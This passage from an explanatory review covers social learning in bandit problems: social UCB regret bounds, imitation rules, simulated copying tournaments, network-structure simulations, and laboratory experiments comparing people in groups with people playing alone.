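The theorems become much more favourable if every learner follows a rule that includes exploration. Celis and Salehi (2017), in *Lean From Thy Neighbor*, start from a standard algorithm known as UCB, which gives each arm a score equal to its average plus a bonus of √(α ln t / 2n). Here t is the round, n is the number of trials of that arm, and α is a constant. The bonus grows slowly for arms that the learner neglects, so the learner keeps returning to them. The social version treats neighbours' results exactly like the learner's own. For α greater than 2, its regret is at most the sum, over all arms except the best, of

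max(0, largest value over t of [2α ln t / Δᵢ − n′ᵢ(t) × Δᵢ]) + α/(α − 2).

Δᵢ is the amount by which arm i falls short of the best arm, and n′ᵢ(t) is the number of times neighbours have tried arm i. Each time a neighbour tries a bad arm, the learner needs to try it one time fewer.

A learner's gain thus depends on what its neighbours do. A neighbour who always pulls the same arm helps little. If b learners can all see each other and use this rule, each one's regret falls from order K ln T to order K ln T / b, and even a central planner could not reduce it by more than a factor of b. If just one neighbour keeps trying arms at random often enough, the learner's regret stops growing with T.

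Celis and Salehi argue that using the rule is an approximate Nash equilibrium, so selfish agents would have little reason to abandon it. The equilibrium is only approximate because a learner could avoid most of its own regret by leaving the trials to the others. That saving is tiny compared with the payoff from a very long game, but it still gives learners an incentive to free-ride.

The bound is also of little use for short games, because it describes how regret grows over a long time. For the three slot machines that pay 30%, 50% and 60%, the bound on a lone learner's regret after 100 pulls is more than 240 coins, but the largest possible regret is 30.

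A delay matters little if payoffs never change. A neighbour's result that arrives d rounds late is still a valid sample of the arm, so the only change to the formula is that n′ᵢ(t) becomes n′ᵢ(t − d). The learner loses only through the choices it makes while it waits, and this loss doesn't grow with the length of the game. In a restless bandit, results can go out of date before they arrive, so the loss recurs for as long as the game lasts.

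### Groups that remember almost nothing

The UCB rule requires a learner to keep a count and an average for every arm. An individual with finite memory can't reliably learn, alone, to pull only the best arm. More memory brings the share of pulls on the best arm closer to 100%, but no finite amount is enough to reach it.

Su, Zubeldia and Lynch (2018), in *Collaboratively Learning the Best Option, Using Bounded Memory*, prove that a large group can learn the best arm even when its members have too little memory to do so alone. Each member remembers only which arm it currently prefers, if any. When its turn comes, it picks another member at random and pulls the arm that member prefers. If the pull yields a reward, it adopts that arm, and otherwise it keeps its old preference. A member with no preference yet pulls a random arm with probability μ instead of asking another member. Members do not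 see each other's payoffs.

This works because members adopt good arms more often. If one arm pays 60% of the time and another 50%, the odds are 6 to 5 that a switch between them is towards the better arm. In a large group this small bias almost always outweighs luck. With two such arms and μ = 1, the theorem guarantees a probability above 99.99% that a group of 1,000 ends up unanimously on the better arm. The guaranteed probability is only about 42% for 100 members, and for 20 the theorem gives no guarantee. These are minimum values, so the real probabilities may be higher.

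Without random trials at the start (μ = 0), nobody ever forms a preference and pure imitation achieves nothing. But once the group is unanimous, nobody explores again, so a small group that has settled on the wrong arm stays there, and a group on the right arm would not notice if another arm became better.

A second paper by Su, Zubeldia and Lynch, *Collaboratively Learning the Best Option on Graphs, Using Bounded Local Memory* (2018), extends the result to networks in which members can consult only their neighbours. It holds, for example, if the network is in one piece and everyone has the same number of neighbours. A large ring in which each member knows two others would therefore almost always learn the best arm, as a large fully connected group does.

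### Copying in proportion to the difference

In *Why imitate, and if so, how?*, Schlag (1998) looked for the best simple rule for a person who sees one other person's choice and payoff between rounds and remembers nothing earlier. He considered only rules that raise expected payoffs whatever the arms' payoff distributions are. The best of these is to copy the other person only if they earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

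Always copying someone who earned more can make a population worse off. Suppose a steady option always pays 5, while a gamble pays 6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.6. When a steady player meets a gambler, the gambler has earned more with probability 0.6, and the steady player switches to the gamble. With probability 0.4 the gambler has earned less and switches to the steady option. The population therefore drifts towards the gamble, which pays less on average.

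Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 10 and that people copy someone who earned more with a probability equal to the difference in payoffs divided by 10. A steady player switches with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and a gambler with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the population tends to move toward the steady option, which has the higher average payoff. For any pair of options, the difference between the two switching probabilities equals the difference between the average payoffs divided by the range, here (5 − 3.6)/10 = 0.14, so the population tends to move toward the better one. Lucky wins still attract copiers, but on average the other encounters outweigh them. *Which one should I imitate?* extends the analysis to people who see two others and finds that a variant of the same rule is best.

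Schlag's guarantee is about expected payoffs. It does not ensure that the population finds the best arm, because perhaps nobody is using it. A small group can also stop using its best arm after a run of bad luck. People who can remember past results could do better than the rule by averaging several of them before switching.

### Choices without payoffs, from people who may not be experts

Schlag's rule requires the learner to know the other person's payoff, and Su and colleagues' rule requires all members to want the same thing. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, consider a learner who sees only the others' choices and doesn't know whether they are experts, are beginners or have different goals.

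Their learner uses its own experience to calculate the probability that each arm is the best. It also estimates each neighbour's habits from recent choices. For every neighbour, it then forms a candidate plan that balances closeness to its own beliefs, closeness to the neighbour's habits, and decisiveness. A quantity called *free energy*, a term from physics, measures this balance. The learner follows the plan with the lowest free energy, which may be its own.

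Here, this comes down to multiplying the learner's probability for each arm by the square of the neighbour's frequency for that arm and adding up the products. The learner follows the neighbour with the largest total. Suppose the learner gives arms A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. After a smoothing step, a neighbour who always plays C counts as playing it 90% of the time and each other arm 5%, for a total of 0.49. A neighbour who always plays A has a total of 0.08, and the learner's own beliefs, scored against themselves, have 0.24. So the learner follows the C player and now plays C more than 99% of the time, although its own evidence made it only 60% sure. A decisive neighbour who agrees with a weak hunch therefore has a great deal of influence, whether or not the hunch is right.

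Mirzaei and colleagues prove that the learner eventually converges on the best arm, because it never entirely stops trying the others. The proof does not show how quickly this happens, so the evidence on speed comes from simulations with ten arms and 2,000 rounds. These compare the learner with Thompson sampling, the algorithm that supplies its own beliefs, running alone. When the only neighbour was another learner, watching it reduced regret, even if the neighbour's algorithm was the weaker one. When the neighbour chose at random or always played the worst arm, the learner soon ignored it and did about as well as it would have alone. Two earlier methods, which assume that other agents are worth following, did badly in some of these cases, though one did better when the neighbour was a true expert.

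In all these simulations only one agent watched others, and the rest either learned alone or did not learn at all. Their choices were therefore independent evidence, unlike those of the people behind Carol in the queue. Mirzaei and colleagues left groups with several social learners for later work.

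## Simulated tournaments and networks of learners

Theorems can cover only copying rules simple enough to analyse. To compare a wider range, researchers can invite people to write rules and run them against each other on a computer. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, report on such a tournament, which had a first prize of €10,000 and used the restless bandit that Nakayama and colleagues later simplified. The organisers received 104 entries, mostly from academics, and two British school pupils finished tenth.

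### A hundred arms and three moves

The simulated world had 100 arms. Each arm's payoff was drawn at random from a distribution in which most payoffs were small and a few were large, and it stayed fixed until a random change replaced it. In every round, an agent made one of three moves. With *Innovate*, it learned the exact payoff of a randomly chosen arm that it did not yet know. With *Observe*, it learned which arm another agent was using and roughly what that arm's payoff was, with some risk of error about both. With *Exploit*, it pulled an arm that it already knew. Only *Exploit* earned a payoff, so learning by either route meant giving up that round's payoff.

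Each agent ran one of the entries and had a 1-in-50 chance of dying in each round. The agents with the highest earnings per round of life were the most likely to leave offspring, which normally ran the same entry as their parent. An entry's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The entries first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under many different conditions.

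The winner of both stages was *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap of Queen's University in Canada. When it learned, it almost always chose Observe. It also made allowance for the age of its information. Suppose that an agent found out i rounds ago that an arm paid w. If m is the agent's estimate of what an average arm pays, and p its estimate of the chance that an arm changes in a given round, discountmachine valued the arm at

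w × (1 − p)^i + m × [1 − (1 − p)^i].

With p = 0.1 and m = 5, an arm that paid 20 five rounds ago is worth 13.9, and an arm that paid 15 in the last round is worth 14.0, so the agent prefers the second arm. The runner-up used the same formula. Among the finalists, only discountmachine also discounted future payoffs when comparing another round of learning with exploiting immediately.

Good entries in the first stage differed from bad ones in three ways. They did most of their learning by Observe, spent few rounds learning overall, and did not wait too long before first exploiting an arm. The finalists also increased their learning within three rounds of a fall in the population's average payoff, which meant that some popular arm had become less rewarding.

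### Why copying won

Neither the organisers nor their committee of experts had expected this result. Earlier theory mostly assumed that searching carried a larger penalty than copying, but here it did not. Observe was even at a disadvantage, since 53% of Observe moves in the first stage added no new arm to the agent's repertoire, usually because the agent already knew the arm it saw.

Copying won because an agent that exploits uses the best arm it knows, so a watcher sees an arm that another agent has already selected from several. Suppose that payoffs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. Innovate then finds an arm with an average payoff of 10, while the best arm known to an agent has an average payoff of 15 if the agent knows two arms and 22.8 if it knows five.

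To test the explanation, Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from this filtering, and copying did badly. They also rewrote discountmachine to learn only by Innovate, and this version came last among the finalists. In a direct contest with the original, it could establish itself only if each arm's payoff had about a one-half chance of changing each round.

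Copiers in this game did not need to judge what they copied, unlike the critical learners of Enquist and colleagues, who had to test it. It was enough that the agents they watched had chosen the best of at least two arms. This filter also relies on each arm giving the same payoff on every pull until it changes, so that an agent learns exactly how good an arm is from a single pull. On slot machines that pay out 50% or 60% of the time, a player learns much less from one pull, so the players' choices would be a weaker filter.

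### Winning is not the same as earning more

The tournament scored each entry by its share of the population, and an entry can take over a population without making anyone better off. Rendell and colleagues also ran each finalist in a population of its own. The higher an entry had finished in the tournament, the less its agents earned on average in these runs. Some lower-placed finalists earned more in their own populations than the mixed population did when all the finalists competed.

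The entries that only copied depended on others to find new arms. When they played only among themselves, new arms came solely from copying errors, in which an agent trying to copy one arm picked up another at random. When the organisers removed these errors, the pure copiers earned little on their own. Discountmachine still won without the errors when it played alongside other strategies, because its rivals found new arms. The organisers called this effect parasitic. It resembles what Rogers found among his snerdwumps, except that here the copiers displaced the mixed strategies instead of settling into a balance with them.

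There is some evidence in the other direction. In the mixed populations of finalists, average payoffs were slightly higher when more of the learning was social (a correlation of 0.16). Among weak entries, more social learning went with much lower payoffs (a correlation of −0.71). Neither correlation measures how an agent's earnings differ from what the same agent would earn playing alone.

### Was the search move too weak?

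The organisers varied the speed of environmental change, the size and frequency of copying errors, and how many agents each Observe move revealed. Entries that relied on copying still performed best under almost all of these conditions. The tests changed parameter values but not the rules of the tournament.

Yoshida and colleagues objected to the rule that Innovate and Observe each took one round, because Innovate returned a random arm while Observe returned an arm that another agent had selected. They therefore let Innovate return the best of several randomly drawn arms. In their version, the average reward was 1.68 for a single arm and 9.63 for the best of ten. They then calculated how two ideal players would do against 120 simple computer agents. Both players knew the game's statistics, but one could learn only by Innovate and the other only by Observe.

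When Innovate returned a single arm, as in the tournament, the observer did far better than the searcher, whether arms changed 10% or 20% of the time. When Innovate returned the best of ten arms, the observer did only slightly better at 10%, and the searcher did better at 20%.

The rate of change matters because information from observing others is one round older than information from Innovate. At a 20% rate of change, an arm found by Innovate still pays the same 80% of the time when the player first uses it, but an observed arm does so only 64% of the time. Observation is also least useful when a good arm suddenly pays nothing and the player needs a replacement, because many other agents were probably using the same arm. A player who looks at what they did in that round is likely to see the arm that has just failed.

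A simulation proves that an outcome follows from a set of rules, but only for the settings tested. The tournament therefore refutes the view that copying helps only when searching takes more resources or carries more risk. Whether copying helps a hunter or a farmer depends on how much they can learn in a day of trying things compared with a day of watching others. The organisers fixed that ratio when they wrote the rules, and Yoshida and colleagues object that the ratio they chose favours watching.

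A tournament also ranks only the entries people submitted. In *Near-Optimal Play in a Social Learning Game*, Carr, Raboin and colleagues instead wrote an algorithm that computes nearly optimal strategies for the same game. They used it to study when copying is the best way to learn and when trial and error is.

### A second tournament, with improvement

Copiers in the first tournament could spread a discovery but not improve on it. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, ran a new tournament with €25,000 in prizes and 51 entries. A fourth move, *Refine*, let an agent use a round to raise the payoff of an arm it knew. Each refinement added less than the one before, but about ten were enough to raise an arm's payoff above that of the best unrefined arm. Agents that copied a refined arm also got the improvements. In other versions, agents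 could choose whom to observe or migrate between populations with different payoffs.

As before, entries did better if they learned little and did most of that learning by copying. Refining generally did not benefit the agent that did it, although every agent was better off in a population where others had refined. This is because of free-riding: an agent that refines gives up payoffs to make something that others can copy with one Observe move. Agents nevertheless reached the highest possible level of refinement in 60% of the simulations that allowed it, because a few entries refined under restricted conditions. One did so only when its agents were old and had few future payoffs to lose.

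Cownden and Lillicrap won again. Their new entry, *farsightpolymorph*, refined arms when it estimated that the population had done little refining. Once it estimated that refinement was high, it stopped refining and behaved almost like the simplest copier, which observes once and exploits that arm for life. Such copiers did worse than refiners in populations with little refinement but could invade them when refinement was high, because almost any arm in use was then a good one and every round spent on learning meant giving up a large payoff.

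Miu and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain why people copy so credulously. That goes some way beyond the simulation, in which refinement never makes anything worse, the copier always gets the whole improvement, and an inventor can't charge for it through a patent or any other means. They acknowledge that refinement can fail in reality and that industrial societies protect inventors. In their tournament, Innovate still returns one random arm, so the second tournament doesn't answer the objection to the first.

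### Slow networks and fast ones

In the first tournament, an agent could observe any other agent that was exploiting. But most learners see only a few others, so a discovery has to pass from one neighbour to the next. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman published simulations in which groups did worse when news travelled faster.

They used a search problem that resembles a bandit with a huge number of related arms. In the version later researchers used, each option is a setting of 15 on/off switches, which makes 32,768 combinations. If each switch has its own separate effect, a learner who flips one at a time and keeps each improvement will always reach the best combination. If the effects depend on each other, the learner can get stuck at a combination that no single flip improves, even though much better ones exist. The payoffs are not random, so unlike a gambler, the learner needs to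 try a combination only once to know its value.

Lazer and Friedman's agents copied whichever neighbour was doing best. When all agents could see each other, they quickly converged on the best combination anyone had found early on and got stuck there. When each agent could see only its nearest neighbours, the group improved more slowly, but different parts of the network kept searching in different places and the group did better in the long run.

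Winter Mason and Duncan Watts then tested people in eight networks and found the reverse. Groups in the faster networks did better, and their members explored more.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, traced the disagreement to the copying rule. They simulated groups of 100 agents in ten networks, including those used by Lazer and Friedman and by Mason and Watts. In each step an agent looked at a few of its contacts, usually three. Under one rule it considered the combination used by the contact with the highest payoff, and under the other it considered the most common combination among those contacts. The agent adopted that combination only if it had a higher payoff than its own. Otherwise it flipped one switch at random and kept the change if its payoff rose.

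Slow networks did better when agents copied the best solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's work, while fast networks did better when agents copied the most common one, as in Mason and Watts's. This is because a group must both search for solutions and spread them. Copying the best spreads solutions quickly, so a slow network helps by leaving more time to search. Copying the most common solution spreads them slowly and prolongs the search, so a fast network helps by speeding up the spread. On hard problems, agents who copied the most common solution among three contacts ended up ahead of those who copied the best in every network, and also ahead of those who never copied. On easy problems, where nobody gets stuck, copying the best was fastest.

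How well this explains Mason and Watts's experiment depends on which strategies their participants used, which nobody measured directly. Barkoczi and Galesic point out that participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution if two or three of their three neighbours had it. That fits the copy-the-most-common rule, but the strategy is inferred from behaviour after the fact. The simulated rule is also safer than conformity in a noisy bandit, because its agents never adopt a popular solution with a lower payoff than their own.

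### Human teams and other ways of sharing

A later experiment favored slow networks. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran data science competitions in which two teams worked on the same problem. They randomly assigned participants to a team in which everyone saw everyone else's solutions or to one in which each member saw only four others' solutions. They report that the team with fewer links did better in every trial, both on its best solution and on its members' average. Participants adopted only solutions that improved on their own, so their copying resembled the copy-the-best rule, although this doesn't prove that they followed it.

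The difference from Mason and Watts's result may also be due to the problem used. In a series of experiments and simulations, *Learning along with others* (2013) found that the best network depended on how hard the best solution was to find, and that groups gained more from a network with distinct neighbourhoods as the difficulty increased.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulated groups whose members could copy one another or combine their different perspectives to find solutions that none of them would have reached alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of people working independently. Slow networks did better when members mostly copied, and fast networks did better when they mostly collaborated. If members collaborated for at least one of the ten rounds before they began to copy, a fully connected group beat a group arranged in a line, because members had pooled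 their ideas before copying made them all alike.

Most of these models let an agent copy a whole solution at once. In the simulations in *How much to copy from others?*, groups did better when members copied only part of a solution, presumably because this gave them new combinations to try instead of duplicates of old ones.

### Sparse links in a noisy bandit

In these network studies, a learner that sees a solution knows exactly what it is worth. Xi and Toyokawa (2025), in *Collective Behavior Emerging from Social Learning Strategies and Network Structures*, studied the question in a true bandit with noisy payoffs. They simulated 50 agents in a ring, each of which could see the choices, but not the payoffs, of its nearest neighbours on either side. The two arms paid 1 and 1.5 on average. In one version the payoffs of both arms varied equally, and in the other the better arm was much riskier.

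An agent chose an arm by combining its own experience with its neighbours' choices. The social part weighted each arm by the number of neighbours using it, raised to a power θ that sets the strength of conformity. If eight neighbours choose arm A, four choose arm B, and θ is 2, the weights are 64 and 16, so the social part gives A a probability of 80%. If the agent's own experience gives A 30% and it weighs the two equally, it picks A 55% of the time.

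When each agent saw only two neighbours, agents did worse than lone learners in the equal-risk version but better in the risky version. A lone learner who has bad luck with the risky arm tends to avoid it, and so never finds out that it is better. This is the *hot stove effect*, named after the cat that sits on a hot stove and never sits on a cold one again. Following two neighbours makes an agent's choices more erratic. This wastes rounds when the agent would have found the better arm anyway, but it gives a learner who had bad luck with the risky arm another chance to try it.

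As each agent saw more neighbours, groups whose agents conformed strongly and reacted sharply to recent payoffs began to diverge, with some groups settling on the better arm and others on the worse. Raising θ had much the same effect, since both changes make a small early majority harder to overturn. In the risky version, giving more weight to neighbours reduced the agents' excessive caution up to a point, beyond which it caused herding on the wrong arm.

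The effect of group size also depended on how much of the group each agent saw. Larger groups herded more often when each agent saw half of the group, but less often when each agent saw ten others regardless of group size.

Xi and Toyokawa made the risky arm the better one in every risky run, so a lone learner's caution was always a mistake and anything that disrupted it could help. If the safe arm had paid more, that caution would have kept lone learners on the right arm, and agents who watched two neighbours would probably have earned less because their choices were more erratic. All agents also had the same number of neighbours and kept the same ones throughout, whereas people can stop watching a neighbour whose choices turn out badly.

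## Laboratory groups compared with people working alone

Simulated agents copy because somebody programmed them to. To find out whether people earn more when they can watch each other, researchers can divide volunteers at random into two sets, one that plays in groups and one that plays alone. Any one volunteer still produces only one of the two scores that make up the gain from social information. But if chance alone decides who plays where, the two sets will tend to be alike in skill and effort. The solitary players' average can then stand in for what the group members would have earned without each other:

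average gain ≈ average score in groups − average score alone

Comparing groups with people working alone is risky without random assignment. If volunteers chose their own condition, the groups might attract people who were already keener on the game, and those people would score higher even if watching others didn't help.

### Groups of five and people in cubicles

Toyokawa and colleagues used this design with 194 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. In each session of six to eight students, the experimenters randomly assigned five to a group and had the rest play alone, which gave 28 groups and 54 solitary players. Everyone sat in a separate cubicle and played a 30-armed bandit for 100 rounds without knowing how many rounds there would be. Before each round, group members saw how many of the five had chosen each option in the previous round.

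The task was hard for a lone player, who had only 100 pulls for 30 options. Each option paid a random amount, spread evenly over a range 150 points wide. The best option averaged 150 points, the two second-best 135 and the eleven worst 75. One pull of a second-best option pays more than one pull of the best about 40% of the time, so it takes many pulls to tell them apart.

The researchers scored each choice from 1 to 6 by the true quality of the option, so a player's total over 100 choices could range from 100 to 600. Group members averaged 397.3 and solitary players 321.7. Someone choosing at random would score about 233, so group members beat chance by nearly twice as much as solitary players did. Group members' choices were worth only about 10% more money, because even the worst options paid something. If watching made no difference, a gap in scores this large would occur by chance in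 about one experiment in 100,000.

The statistical model behind that calculation included an effect for each group because, in group experiments, members can influence one another's scores. If five members follow each other to a good option, one lucky find produces five high scores, so 140 group members provide less evidence than 140 separate people.

An average gain of about 76 points could come from very different individual gains. Every member might have gained 76 points, or three members of each group might have gained 140 while the other two lost 20. Random assignment makes the people comparable, but their situations may still differ in more than one way. Group members had to wait in each round until all five had finished, while solitary players did not, so a slower pace may have helped the groups a little. Separating the effect of pace from the effect of seeing others' choices would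 require a third condition, in which people play at a group's pace without seeing its choices.

A later experiment, *Insights about the common generative rule underlying an information foraging task* (2022), found a gain for pairs in a bandit with related options. All participants first played ten practice trials alone, and those later put in pairs did about as well as those who stayed solo. Over the next six games of 25 trials, members of pairs scored 3.3 points more on average than solo players (95% interval 1.4 to 5.2). Their advantage grew during each game, but they were not clearly more likely to find the best option. The pairs seem to have gained mainly by settling on a good option sooner.

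### Who does the searching

Toyokawa and colleagues counted a choice as exploratory if the player picked any option other than the one that had earned them the most in total so far. Group members explored less often than solitary players. The estimated odds of exploring in a group were between 20% and 76% of the odds for someone alone.

As the game went on, group members split into some who explored in most rounds and others who hardly explored at all. Toyokawa and colleagues call the first "information producers" and the second "information scroungers". Within groups, members who explored more tended to earn less (a correlation of −0.52).

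This looks like the free-riding that economists' models predict, but the evidence is indirect. Even a perfectly cooperative group would explore less per person, because five people who share what they find each need fewer trials. Free-riding would mean that members explored less than was best for the group, and the experiment did not measure that.

The definition of exploration is also a problem because it counts moving to somebody else's find as exploring. Suppose a group member has earned 1,800 points from 20 plays of a mediocre option, then sees three others on the best option and joins them. At 150 points a pull, the new option needs about 12 rounds to overtake the old one's total, and until then the researchers would count this copier as an explorer. This inflates the exploration count only for groups, so it doesn't threaten the finding that groups explored less. But it blurs the line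 between producers and scroungers, because some of the "producers" may have been people who kept following others from one option to the next.

Exploring is linked to earning less, but low earnings could cause exploration as well as result from it, because a member who has found nothing good has a strong reason to keep looking.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people explore less in groups. Morishita and Suzuki report that participants in several group bandit tasks explored less than people working alone, while the group's performance improved. In another study, participants who played alongside highly exploratory agents explored more. People may therefore imitate how much others explore as well as what they choose.

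### Adding star ratings

Fourteen of the 28 groups could also see the members' average rating of each option. These ratings were a poorer guide to quality than the counts of choices, and the groups that had them made worse choices in the last 20 rounds.

The statistical evidence for that second result is weak. If ratings had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one between the two kinds of group over the whole game would arise by luck in 11% of experiments (p = 0.11), and researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%. The groups with ratings improved less over time (p = 0.0448), and p was 0.0488 for the last 20 rounds. With only 14 groups of each kind, different luck in one or two groups could have raised either p-value above 0.05.

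Toyokawa and colleagues also suggest that ratings may have done harm by keeping groups searching when they should have settled. Among the groups with ratings, those that rated more often scored lower (a correlation of −0.61). In a round-by-round analysis, more ratings in one round were followed by more exploration in the next, and people who had just explored were more likely to rate what they found. But rating was voluntary, and a group that hadn't yet found a good option would probably both explore and rate more than a group that had. The round-by-round analysis can't distinguish that possibility from an effect of the ratings themselves.

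Players in the experiment could benefit from what misled members of their group discovered. Reviewers on shopping websites have less reason to send other customers off to explore, so the experiment has limited bearing on those sites.

### Payoffs first, then the majority

A control group can show that people gained from watching others, but not what they paid attention to. McElreath, Lubell and colleagues (2005) studied this in *Applying evolutionary models to the laboratory study of social learning*, using a farming game in which players could see what their neighbours had planted but not how much it had yielded. Players were very interested in their neighbours at first but soon lost interest.

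In *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008) then let players see the yields as well. The 163 students played in groups of four to seven and chose between wheat and potatoes for 60 seasons, split into four "farms" of 15. The better crop averaged 13 units and the other 10, and which crop was better could change from one farm to the next. Information about neighbours was hidden in on-screen boxes until a player moved the mouse over them, so the software recorded exactly what each player had looked at.

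Players opened the boxes for more than half of their neighbours even late in each farm, and they looked at yields slightly more often than at crops. The researchers tested how well five candidate rules predicted 7,900 choices. Under the rule that predicted best, by a wide margin, players compare the average yields of the two crops among the people they can see. They take the better crop if the averages clearly differ and the more common crop if the averages are close.

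Suppose a player sees two plots of wheat that yielded 13.2 and 12.8 and two of potatoes that yielded 10.1 and 9.9. The rule favours wheat because its average is higher. Suppose instead that one plot of wheat yielded 11.5 and three of potatoes yielded 11.2, 11.0 and 11.6. The averages are nearly equal, so the rule favours potatoes because three people planted them. Choosing potatoes is sensible if those three have learned something over the season, but a mistake if they merely started with potatoes.

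The researchers had expected people to look at payoffs first because, in their simulation of a population of evolving learners, rules that used payoffs took over unless the environment was extremely changeable or almost perfectly stable. Just after a change, most of the population is choosing the worse option, so copying the majority makes matters worse, but looking at payoffs can still reveal the better option.

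Players learned much faster in this game than in the earlier version without yields, and most of their improvement came between the first and second seasons. This suggests seeing neighbours' payoffs helps, but the comparison is between separate experiments. The 2008 game had no solitary players, so it can't show how much anyone gained from watching.

Neighbours may also have mattered less than the winning rule suggests. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, that rule scored 0.40, while a rule that ignored neighbours scored about 0.36. The setting also made it easy to copy by payoff, because each yield came from a single known choice and players saw it without error. Outside the experiment, someone with a healthy neighbour cannot easily tell whether to copy the neighbour's diet, religion or family life.

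### Groups whose members come and go

In both farming games, group members started together and so were equally experienced. Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020), in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, varied experience within groups. Two groups of four players farmed on opposite sides of a river for 100 rounds, choosing among four crops, with a different best crop on each side. Every five rounds, the groups swapped one player each. Every 25 rounds, the best crops could also change on both sides at once. Players could see which crops their group had planted in the previous round and how long each member had been on that side of the river, but not what the others had earned.

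Copying is a good idea for players who have just crossed the river, because they join people who already know the local conditions. When the best crop changes for everybody, there is nothing useful to copy because nobody knows the new one. In the five rounds after a crossing, 53% of group members were growing the best crop, compared with 31% after a general change.

The 200 players responded largely as this difference suggests they should. After crossing, they relied heavily on the others, favoured the majority's crop, and did better than chance in their first round in the new place. After a general change, they began below chance because they kept planting what had worked before, and they then relied more on their own results. After both kinds of change, players also tended to copy the members who had been there longest. This was less well adapted to a general change, after which long residence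 is no longer a sign of knowing the best crop.

Another 37 people played the same game alone. They learned more slowly, with no clear difference between when they had moved and when conditions had changed. This suggests that the groups' quick recovery after a crossing came from watching others. The comparison is weaker than the Japanese one because the solitary players were a small, additional sample, although their average age, about 30, was almost the same as that of the group players.

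Within the groups, players who relied more on social information earned more (a correlation of 0.35). Deffner and colleagues say this happened because enough members were still learning for themselves to keep track of the best crop. Copying therefore helped partly because others copied little, as in Rogers's model. The correlation also fits Toyokawa and colleagues' finding that explorers earn less than other members of their groups. Both results compare people who share a group, so neither measures what a copier or an explorer would have earned alone.

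### Watching a predecessor

In a group, everyone's behaviour affects what everyone else sees. One-way designs avoid this by letting a participant watch someone who cannot watch back. The researcher can then control what the participant sees, but cannot study free-riding or herding, which require people to react to each other.

The 30-armed experiment by Suganuma and colleagues, in which a newcomer watched a computer program with a head start, also tested how long people want to keep watching. The students earned whatever the program earned while they watched, and after 15 trials they could take over at any time. At least half took over at the first opportunity, whichever kind of information they had. The researchers suggest that watching was boring and that people tend to prefer acting to waiting. Students who could see only payoffs tended to wait longer, and seven of those 62 watched until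 the limit at trial 60. Waiting made sense for them because they were earning a decent income from options they could not have found by themselves.

After taking over from the program, the students did not copy it closely. About half of those who had seen both its choices and its payoffs spread their own choices over the options quite differently. Students who had seen only the choices or only the payoffs chose worse options than the program over the same period. Suganuma and colleagues conclude that people make too little use of what a predecessor shows them. They suggest the students may have thought the program was sticking to options it knew without having searched enough.

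The program is a demanding standard, however, because it had already made 15 choices that no student saw and it kept learning after the student took over. In a pilot, 91 other people played the same game alone, but the researchers used those results to build an average player for the program to imitate rather than as a control group.

### Choosing whom to watch

In most experiments, the researcher decides whom a participant can watch, whereas people outside the laboratory choose for themselves and often have to rely on reputation. Selbing, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of described demonstrator ability on brain and behavior*, had 45 people learn to avoid electric shocks by choosing between two options. Before choosing, participants watched a demonstrator whom the researchers had described as either one of the best or one of the worst at the task, though all the demonstrators actually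 chose at random.

Participants rated the performance of demonstrators labelled "best" more highly than that of demonstrators labelled "worst" and copied them more, but they did equally well with both. This contradicts an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, in which people learned better from demonstrators with a good reputation. About half of the participants had some tendency to copy or avoid the demonstrator's choices, even though those choices contained no information and participants could see for themselves which choices led to shocks.

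In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* (Morishita, Murawski and colleagues, 2025), participants watched two players make 30 choices each among three options, which paid off 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. They then picked one player to watch for another 60 rounds, choosing an option themselves after each of that player's turns. They never saw the results of their own choices, so they could learn only by watching. They believed the players were earlier participants, but both were computer programs that differed only in how randomly they chose.

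Most participants preferred the less random partner. In the main experiment, with 55 people, a typical participant picked the more random partner only about a quarter of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a partner who tries everything reveals what all three options pay, at no loss to the watcher, whereas one who settles early may reveal little about the other two.

Participants may have chosen the less random partner for its success rather than its predictability. That partner also picked the best option more often, so the design can't separate the two explanations. When Morishita and colleagues estimated the influence of each quality separately, the partner's success mattered most and its predictability mattered less. The amount of information that the partner's choices provided had no reliable effect. They present this analysis as exploratory and suggest a further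 experiment with partners who are equally successful but explore to different degrees.

People who preferred the steadier partner relied more on copying what the partner did, while people who preferred the more random one paid relatively more attention to which choices brought rewards. The preference could have caused the difference in learning, or the reverse. People who had each kind of partner at least once copied the steadier one more, so part of the difference probably comes from the partner rather than the person.

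Participants in this game chose the best option 73% of the time in a practice round, where they learned from their own results, and 71% of the time in the main task, where they saw only their partner's. The comparison is rough because the practice round came first and was a single game, but it suggests that another player's results can largely replace one's own. The experiment doesn't show whether participants were wise to prefer the steadier partner, because people who chose different kinds of partner also learned in different ways. To find out, a researcher would have to assign partners at random, as Toyokawa and colleagues assigned people to groups, and compare how well the watchers did.

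## A minimum estimate of the gain from a solitary benchmark

A control group requires extra people to play alone. Yoshida and colleagues avoided this by comparing a solitary benchmark with the scores of people who could watch others.

Let H be the average score of people who can watch others, and A the average the same people would have earned alone. Let I be the solitary benchmark, the average score of a lone player so good that nobody learning alone could do better. Then

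gain = H − A, and A ≤ I, so gain ≥ H − I.

If H is 8 and I is 6, people gained at least 2 points by watching others. If they would have earned only 4 alone, they gained 4, and the estimate misses half of that. The estimate is too low by I − A, the difference between a perfect player's score and an ordinary person's score when each plays alone.

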